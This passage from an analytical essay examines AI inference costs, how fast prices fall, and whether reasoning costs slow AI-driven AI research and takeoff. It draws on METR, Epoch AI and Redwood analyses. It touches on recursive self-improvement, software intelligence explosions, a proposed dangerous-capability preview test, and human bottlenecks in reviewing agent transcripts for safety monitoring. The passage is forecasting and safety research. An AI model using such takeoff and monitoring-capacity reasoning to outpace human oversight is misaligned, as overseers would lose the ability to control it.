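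Looking further ahead is much harder. On AISI's simulated corporate network, an attack takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The largest gain AISI reports from a further tenfold increase in tokens is 59%, which would have given GPT-4o one more step. If each further tenfold increase also added one step, GPT-4o would have needed about 100 million times more tokens to match Opus 4.6. Better training methods probably account for much of the difference between the two models, but extra inference on GPT-4o could not have revealed their effect either.

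The LessWrong author wanted to use previews to make dangerous abilities less of a surprise. Before training GPT-9, for example, a developer could give GPT-8, which it had already tested for safety, 100 times the usual inference compute and ask it to design a biological weapon. If GPT-8 failed, the author argued, GPT-9 would also fail with the usual amount. A reader thought it unwise to give a model that much compute to find out whether it was dangerous. The author replied that engineers already test dangerous designs in simulation before building them.

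Success in such a test would be a valuable warning that could come before the new model existed, but failure would provide little reassurance. At an exchange rate of 0.7, 100 times the inference would not be enough to preview a model with 100 times the training, and GPT-8 might plateau where GPT-9 would keep improving. Someone could also give GPT-9 100 times the usual inference once it was available.

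## What frontier AI work costs, and how fast the price falls

The claim that the first human-level system will have a small initial impact depends partly on how its cost compares with a person's pay, and on how fast that cost falls. Existing models provide evidence about both, but people who have studied the same data disagree widely.

### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizons, mostly on software tasks. These horizons have grown exponentially for years, but the usual chart doesn't show what the work costs. In December 2025, Ord tried to work out that cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

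He calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of having it do a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours a skilled human would need. If a model does a two-hour task for $30, its hourly cost is $15, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If task length and cost per task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than that, the best models become less competitive with people every year, even as their horizons keep growing.

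METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets the model work until its performance levels off. Sometimes METR stops soon after that point, and sometimes it spends many times more than the result required, so it could not simply give Ord a list of costs. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against its budget per task, with both axes logarithmic.

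Write C for the budget per task, H for the time horizon and h for the hourly cost. Since h = C/H,

log H = log C − log h

Each hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower hourly costs lie further to the left. A human engineer stays on one line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. A model's curve climbs steeply at first, then flattens. Ord finds the leftmost line that touches the curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest where they touch, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, doubling the budget less than doubles the length of task the model can do. He also marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth and a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that the choice of one tenth is arbitrary.

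The lines give these hourly costs:

| Worker | Cheaper work | Longer or harder work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |

GPT-5's budget rises from about $10 for a 45-minute task to $240 for a two-hour task, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. The customer also pays for failed attempts, and the model fails half of the tasks at its horizon.

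On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and practical use of AI will fall further and further behind it.

Ord's most important caveat is that the prices shown for OpenAI's models, which look surprisingly expensive, may be too high. METR only estimated them from o1's prices, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much, its $350 would become $117, just below the human rate. A similar METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars also shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Since o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the upward trend, an error in their prices could remove most of it. The dollar chart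 also covers few models, and some of its curves jump at the end because the model did not submit an answer until the last moment.

### Longer tasks naturally use more tokens

In February 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model uses more tokens to write a program than to fix one line, just as an engineer charges more. If a task would take a person ten hours instead of one, and the model uses ten times as many tokens, the model's cost is still the same share of the human cost. Greenblatt counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model achieved it by raising that share.

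Developers can keep making progress if AI's cost stays a constant share of human cost, because longer tasks are also worth more. If progress depends on raising that share, it must stop or wait for prices to fall once the AI costs as much as a person. For tasks with easily checked answers, Greenblatt expects a long stretch in which doubling the time horizon takes eight times as much compute. Each doubling would then quadruple the hourly cost. A system that starts at 3% of human cost would reach 12%, then 48%, then 192%, so its horizon could grow only about sixfold before it cost as much as a person.

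Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing longer tasks at about the same share of human cost. He made an exception for some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending more relative to human cost. But he illustrated his argument with invented data, so his curves aren't evidence of which kind of progress happened. One reader proposed checking whether inference costs were doubling faster than time horizons.

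### What METR's successful runs cost

A LessWrong contributor later ran a similar check on METR's public data. For each model, they selected successful runs on tasks close to its 50% time horizon, estimated the cost of those runs from token counts and market prices, and divided that by what a person would have cost. Recent leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, or $3.60 an hour if a person costs $120 an hour. That percentage had not risen as time horizons grew.

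The contributor also counted a run as a success only if it stayed below a spending limit. Horizons doubled about every three months both with no limit and with a limit of one thirty-second of human cost. Some models dropped out at the strictest limits, but enough recent ones remained to sustain the trend.

Ord's figures are much higher because the budget on METR's chart is a maximum that applies to every task. A model's measured horizon depends partly on how often it completes tasks longer than that horizon, and those tasks need a larger budget. In effect, Ord's method can divide the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while under Ord's method the model needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models the contributor checked, the method overstated the median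 hourly cost by 9 to 64 times.

This seems like a better estimate to me of what a typical successful task costs, though Ord's figures still show how large a budget a model needs to reach its headline horizon.

The 3% figure is also limited because it covers only successful runs, and models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Including failed runs made little difference for most models, but it noticeably raised the figures for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive.

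Someone also has to find out which runs failed. Let c be the cost of one attempt and v the cost of checking it, both as shares of what a person would charge for the task, and let p be the chance of success. If a customer repeats the attempt until one succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance, the expected cost is

(c + v) / p

With c at 3% and p at 50%, the work costs 6% of the human price if checking is free. If checking takes a person a tenth as long as doing the task, the work costs 26%. If retrying also never helps, a person has to do the half of the tasks that the model fails, and the cost rises to 63%. AI is cheaper in all three cases, but in the last two most of the cost is human time, which won't fall with the price of tokens.

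### What models cost in 2026

Newer figures also show that price is a poor guide to ability. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions that don't require physical work. According to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, the models' average costs and pass rates were as follows, with the cost per passed task worked out from them:

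| Model | Cost per task | Pass rate | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $15.70 | 22% | $71 |
| GPT-5.5 | $3.80 | 24% | $16 |

At $120 an hour, $71 pays for about 36 minutes of a person's time and $16 pays for about eight minutes. If a person would take longer than that to do the tasks the AI passed, the AI work is cheaper, not counting the cost of checking it.

The price differences can be even larger on narrower work. The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) gave models 21 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 52 of 63 attempts for $3.31 in total, or about five cents an attempt. Grok 4.6 had the same success rate but cost fifteen times as much, so its price greatly overstates what that level of performance had to cost.

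The price of leading models can still rise from one release to the next. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, puts GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that Astra costs about 75% more per task at the highest reasoning setting. Another comparison reached a conflicting result. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* attributes such conflicts to differences in prompts, reasoning settings, reuse of earlier text and the software around the model.

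Astra may also be faster. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations. If they are right, a more expensive model can still finish sooner, so costly reasoning does not have to make AI slow.

Astra's work on the Erdős problems is a more extreme example. Epoch AI spent about $44,000 per solved problem, including failed attempts, enough to pay someone $120 an hour for nine weeks of full-time work. This seems cheap for problems that mathematicians had left open for years, though nobody knows how long a person would have needed to solve them.

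For other work, AI models don't yet perform well enough for their hourly cost to matter much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's research. None met its standard for employees.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Ord compared models that were among the best available at their release, so his chart shows little about what the same abilities cost a year later. Denain's reply for Epoch AI focuses on how that cost falls. Distillation and better training let smaller models match older large ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and software and chips become more efficient.

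In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the dollar cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Denain estimates that prices overall fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year.

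His example is an AI that can build a complex piece of software for $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, it costs $10,000 and then $2,000. He warns that the price decline may slow, because very small models may be unable to do long independent tasks however well developers train them. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

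Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the fall with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is log(s / (1 − s)), which allows for the way scores flatten near zero and 100%. The last coefficient, β₂, gives the change in price over time at a constant score. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance:

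| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The last interval, for software repairs, is wide enough to include a price increase. This is unfortunate, because software repairs are the closest of the three to paid work.

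Part of the fall comes from competition. Many companies can offer downloadable models at close to the cost of running them, and for these models the price of a given mock AIME score fell by a factor of 4.7 a year instead of 11.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.4 of that to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of roughly three to better algorithms. A company that runs its own model would not benefit from smaller profit margins, so its costs may fall more slowly than the prices its customers pay.

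Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even though the price of reaching a given score fell. The cost rose because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to reach higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the models with the best combinations of price and performance was about half as fast when cost was held constant. On the other two benchmarks, the difference was much smaller.

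By Greenblatt's test, this rise in cost is evidence of inference scaling, since people don't take longer each year to answer the same questions. METR's tasks do not show the same rise. The benchmark costs also started so low that they could grow a lot before AI cost as much as a person. Even at 30 cents per GPQA question, an early version of o3 cost only as much as nine seconds of a person's work at $120 an hour.

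That 30-cent figure comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same 75% score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times cheaper. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell about 75-fold a year when the score was newly reached, and 4.7-fold a year after two years.

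The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers prices since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the figures for earlier years are extrapolations. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report also raises the problem that developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Companies may also charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, which would make prices fall faster than costs at first.

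Two readers of Roodman and Bye's summary raised further objections. One thought the price of finished work would fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval. The other suspected that investors were subsidising AI companies' low prices. The first objection is probably more serious for takeoff, since human checking does not get cheaper when AI does. Subsidies could make prices misleading in any one year, but they would have to grow enormously to explain a 13-fold fall every year.

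### Why one price index falls much more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a far smaller decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability scale based on 64 benchmarks to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices barely changed, and nearly all the decline came from companies releasing better models at similar prices. The price for equal ability did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

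Zhu's index averages over the models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid, whereas Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of reaching a given score. The index also measures the price per token, so it misses savings from shorter reasoning. In Denain's FrontierMath example, the price per token nearly tripled while the cost of reaching the score fell by two thirds. When an AI becomes cheaper than a person depends more on the lowest cost of completing the task than on the average price of a token.

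Zhu also tried to measure the price per task. The paper's November revision withdraws the result reported in the first version, from August 2026, and gives three estimates for different periods. These correspond to yearly rises of 36% and 120% and a yearly fall of 38%, and all three are compatible with no change. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months as well. The estimates therefore provide little evidence for or against a rapid fall in the cost of completed work.

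### How long an expensive system would stay expensive

Suppose the first system able to do a job costs k times as much as a person, and the price of that ability falls r-fold a year. After t years, it costs k / rᵗ times as much as a person. It reaches parity when k / rᵗ = 1, so

t = ln k / ln r

The delay grows with the logarithm of the initial cost. A system that costs 100 times as much as a person therefore takes only twice as long to reach parity as one that costs ten times as much:

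| Yearly fall in price | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Zhu's price per token) | 2.2 years | 4.5 years | 9 years |
| 3 times (better algorithms alone) | 1 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 times | 8 months | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 13 times | 5 months | 11 months | 1.8 years |

On Ord's reading, o3 at its full horizon cost about three times as much as a person, so its cost would fall to a person's within a year at any of the faster rates. If the LessWrong contributor's figure of 3% is right, o3 never cost more than a person for such tasks. A large k is more likely when a developer uses an extreme setting to show what is possible. For example, at about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle, o3 would have cost 150 times as much as a person who charged $120 an hour and needed ten minutes.

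The initial rate of price decline matters most, because that is when the system is expensive. If prices fall 75-fold per year at first and the rate slows steadily to 4.7-fold per year over two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, a system with k = 100 reaches parity in about 16 months, and one with k = 10 in about seven. But these rates come from benchmark questions, and prices for long projects may not fall at the same rates.

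Failures and checking lengthen the delay. If a customer repeats failed attempts, parity requires (k / rᵗ + v) / p = 1, which gives

t = ln(k / (p − v)) / ln r

With a 50% success rate and checking that costs a tenth as much as the task, the delay grows by about five months if prices fall tenfold a year, or seven months if they fall fivefold. The effect is modest until checking becomes very expensive. If the cost of checking as a share of the task's cost (v) is as large as the success rate (p), the AI never reaches parity, even if its tokens are free.

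Differences in wages also spread automation over time. If prices fell tenfold a year, a system that initially cost $1,000 an hour would match the price of a person who charges $500 after about four months, and of one who charges $25 after about 19 months. If the system could do both jobs equally well, automating the better-paid one would save money first.

The formula assumes that prices follow costs, which may not happen if a human-level system causes a surge in demand for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Buyers could bid up the price of a very useful system even as each task took less compute.

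## Does the cost of reasoning limit AI research done by AI?

When an AI company uses its own chips to improve its own models, the price customers pay matters less than the other work those chips could be doing. If that work is very valuable, AI may be slow to speed up its own development, and its abilities could grow more slowly after reaching human level, even if customers soon get cheap AI.

### How AI research can speed itself up

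Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split the feedback loop behind takeoff into two steps. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same compute, and that model then helps to find still better algorithms. Working against this, good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The paper defines a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no people or chips. It happens when

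(return to research) × (research effort from ability) × (ability from better algorithms) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the factors is below 1, growth slows unless the developer keeps adding researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They put the third at 6.5, on a scale where one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies ability by about 2.7. The second factor must therefore exceed about 0.15, so each extra index point has to make research about 15% more productive.

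There is almost no direct evidence about that second factor. As a rough check, the paper notes that Claude models have gained 16 points since early 2025 and that Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which works out to a gain of 9% per point. It warns that the engineers' figure is very likely too high. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill add that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

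The cost of reasoning affects the second factor, which equals γ × S in the paper. S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and γ measures how much more research a better model does with the same inference compute. The exchange rates Villalobos and Atkinson found in 2023 imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop sustains itself only if AI inference makes up about half of all research spending. At 0.15, the loop would fall just short of sustaining itself even if all research spending went to AI inference.

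Cunningham and colleagues think S is still small. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of 9% per point, which would require S to be between 30% and 60%. Either the engineers exaggerate, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect, or the old estimates of γ are too low for today's models.

A high cost of reasoning does not by itself weaken the feedback loop in which AI improvements speed up AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, as in an epidemic. When the ratio is above 1, small improvements compound. In the paper's simplest model, raising the baseline productivity of research speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so lowering it should slow progress without changing the ratio either. If AIs doing research need ten times as much reasoning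 as people expected, research should be slower from the start, but each improvement should still lead to the same proportional improvement later.

Better models add less to research if they also need more reasoning per task. At a γ of 0.3, a one-point gain on the index lets the same inference compute produce 35% more research. If the better model also uses 35% more compute for the same task, that gain disappears. To cancel the whole gain at the recent pace of 14 points a year, reasoning per task would have to grow between 8-fold and 67-fold a year, depending on γ. The cost of running the best models on benchmarks has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, which would matter a lot if γ is low. But on METR's software tasks, the cost of successful runs has not risen relative to what a person would charge. There is therefore some reason to think that long reasoning weakens the loop, but not much to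 suggest that it stops it.

The loop can also stall for reasons unrelated to inference. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and after that AI has to improve the other process or progress stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect AI to be much better at some parts of model training than others.

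### One stock of chips, four uses

A developer needs chips to run its AI researchers, test their ideas, train the next model and serve customers. The illustrative fleet of 100,000 chips might be split so that 10,000 run AI researchers, 40,000 run experiments, 10,000 train the next model and 40,000 serve customers. If AI needs ten million tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day, the 10,000 chips running AI researchers would do the daily work of 86,400 people.

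Now suppose the research gets harder and each of those tasks takes 100 million tokens. The developer has these options:

| Chips running AI researchers | Where the extra chips come from | Human workdays of research per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | nowhere | 8,640 |
| 50,000 | all the customers' chips, or all the experiments' | 43,200 |
| 100,000 | everything else | 86,400 |

At $4 per chip-hour, a day's research still costs only about $111, so the developer has no reason to go back to human researchers to save money. Its problem is a shortage of chips. If it takes chips from customers, it loses revenue that would have bought more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a feedback loop of its own. If it takes them from training, the next model arrives later. If it takes them from experiments, its AI researchers will have plenty of ideas they can't test.

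Experiments take up more compute than the example suggests. The paper cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models. The rest went to experiments and to training whose results were never used directly in a public product.

A real developer would probably take some chips from each use, keep long reasoning for the research that needs it most, and distil what it could. But leaving the allocation alone may do less harm than the 90% loss of AI research labour suggests, because each remaining workday of research would come with 111 chip-hours of experiments instead of 11. How much that helps depends on whether thinking or experiments limit progress.

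### Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

Researchers have debated this mainly in connection with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Tom Davidson considers the best objection to this scenario in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection is that developers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take compute, so past a certain point additional AI researchers would be waiting for chips.

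Epoch AI has made this objection precise with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here, Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking, and α is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at 0.5. Y, K and L all start at 1, which represents today's level. The parameter ρ measures how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, no amount of thinking can push progress past a certain speed. One study's estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, and Epoch AI argued that an explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

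The formula also shows what expensive reasoning would do. Suppose a developer expected to have 1,000 times today's amount of thinking, but the high cost of reasoning leaves it with only 100 times:

| ρ | Maximum speed | Speed with 1,000 times the thinking | Speed with 100 times | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 19% |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 43% |
| 0 | none | 31.6 | 10 | 68% |

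The more tightly experiments limit progress, the less it matters that reasoning is expensive. Someone who expects a slow takeoff because experiments take so much compute therefore can't add the full effect of expensive reasoning on top. The two brakes overlap. (The table holds compute for experiments fixed. If the developer moves chips from experiments to reasoning, it gets some of the lost thinking back but has fewer experiments.)

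Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives several reasons for expecting compute to matter less in AI research than capital does in manufacturing. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best. He also finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, because abundant thinking could do so much to design better experiments and stop bad ones early. That last reason is mostly intuition, as he partly admits when he says a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

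Davidson's strongest argument is that each experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that efficiency doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a fair point against the strict version of the objection. But total compute and the number of researchers both grew rapidly in those years, so the record is weak evidence about what happens when the supply of chips is fixed.

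Some evidence also supports the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If good algorithms help only in large models, small experiments will miss some of them, and a developer that stops adding compute may be unable to use the ones it finds. But the paper suggests the gap may instead exist because developers were planning to build large models and looked for algorithms that suited them.

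Davidson mentions an extreme case in which AI researchers do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so that thinking replaces experiments completely. He doesn't suggest that anyone would do this, but it shows why the argument has to include the compute used for reasoning. In the illustrative fleet, a model that did one multiplication per token would use 400 billion operations to simulate a single multiplication. Thinking saves compute only when it replaces an experiment that would have used more.

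One commenter objected that both sides use the formula as if today's mix of researchers and chips were the natural starting point, even though compute has been growing much faster than the number of researchers. The commenter imagined a world with the same chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is rather slow. With a ρ of −0.4, Bob would calculate that no number of superintelligent colleagues could make progress more than six times as fast as he does alone. Yet a normal AI company surely makes progress more than six times as fast as Bob. If today's companies also have too few researchers for their chips, the ceiling is higher than the table shows.

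Attempts to measure ρ directly have not settled much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the answer depends on how compute is defined. Thinking seems able to replace compute easily if compute means total research compute, but not if it is measured against the size of frontier experiments. Another objection in that post is that the formula describes one moment, whereas in an intelligence explosion each period's discoveries change what the next period can do.

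Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines such an explosion as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, within a year and with no new hardware. The wide range is warranted. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for experiments to resolve the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

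### Davidson's model and the first AI researchers

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model covers hardware research, rising spending on compute and the effects of automating only part of the work, as well as software, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Partial automation is especially relevant when AI is expensive to run, since a developer short of chips would first automate the research tasks that need the least reasoning.

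A forum post from before o1, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, builds a simpler model around the deployment overhang. In one comparison, when the developer raises investment three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. If the model ignores the extra AI researchers that the larger cluster can run, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. Several of the model's parameters are arbitrary, and the post describes its numbers as much more illustrative than predictive.

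The post also anticipates the argument about reasoning models, suggesting that running ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029 could be safer than starting with 10,000 cheap ones in 2030. The developer would get there early by paying a thousandfold premium for elaborate software that makes a weaker model perform better. However, the post assumes that 100 times as many copies of a researcher produce only ten times as much research, since they are all alike. By that rule, having a thousandth of the copies would still cut research output about 32-fold, though not a thousandfold.

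The post also checks this result in the online version of Davidson's model, where raising the growth of spending again made takeoff faster. This supports the claim about investment but doesn't test the effect of expensive reasoning, because the cost of running each AI researcher stayed the same.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that when AI can fully automate research at an AI company, the company will be able to run about 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which amounts to a million excellent researchers. He gets the 50 by multiplying the gains from working without rest (3x), thinking faster (5x), coordinating better (2x) and switching between more and less compute as needed (2x), and rounding down the result, 60.

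If each task took ten times more reasoning than Greenblatt assumes, the company would have the equivalent of 100,000 researchers instead of a million, which could still do far more research than its human staff. Greenblatt also guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) brings three times as many copies of the AI, 1.25 times the speed and better judgement. Ignoring the better judgement, the company would need 1.7 such increases to get back to a million. His median guess is six in the first year, so at that pace the shortage would last about three and a half months. It would last longer in practice, because a company with fewer AI researchers would progress more slowly. On these numbers, the extra reasoning delays the fast part of takeoff by months rather than years, but every number here is a guess, and a hundredfold shortage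 would be much more serious.

### What held back AI researchers in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research organisation uses agents, which are AI systems that work through tasks on their own with tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, it was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, though this measures how long the agents ran rather than how much they achieved.

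Reliability was clearly one limit. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't say how much help each intervention gave, which could have ranged from a one-line correction to an hour of debugging. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

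The cost of inference does not seem to have deterred OpenAI's researchers much. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. An eight-hour day of human work at $120 an hour costs $960, so OpenAI was letting some of its staff use several times that much in inference. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

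The median was only about $150 in early July. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump may reflect Astra's higher price. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so if researchers switched entirely from Sol to Astra, a fourfold rise in spending would buy only 1.6 times as many tokens.

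Chips for experiments look like a more serious constraint. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for safety reasons, and over the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved about 85% of the freed chips to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. Any chips that OpenAI gives to AI researchers' reasoning are therefore unavailable for other work its staff want to do.

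Anthropic published its own figures later that month. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from internal records, rated on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

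The index measures Claude's share of the work but not how much Claude speeds up research. If the 26% had previously taken up 26% of researchers' time and Claude now did it instantly, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work.

Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. If each wrote 100 tokens a second without pausing, they would need about 3% of the illustrative fleet. Real agents spend time waiting for programs to finish and rereading long documents, so the true share could be higher or lower. Still, running 30,000 agents doesn't necessarily take a large share of a leading company's chips.

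The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Cheaper tokens would not help with that unless the company trusted AI to do the reviewing. Human attention also limits safety monitoring. One of Anthropic's systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most important cases.

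METR tested more directly whether money could buy better research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then let six AI models work on the task with up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, that would buy an improvement of about 4%, but the agents made only small contributions. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is not much evidence, but a lack of good ideas seems to have limited the models here more than their budget did.

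*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low branches. Adding robots clears those branches sooner but doesn't help them reach higher ones. Longer reasoning might let agents do harder research, and then its cost would begin to matter. In Epoch AI's November test, no model did real research tasks to the standard Epoch expects of employees, which also suggests that ability was still a tighter limit than cost.

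That could change quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it may still be small, but it can't keep growing at that rate for long without taking chips from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on inference, which would show how close they are to having to make that tradeoff.

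## What the argument changes in forecasts

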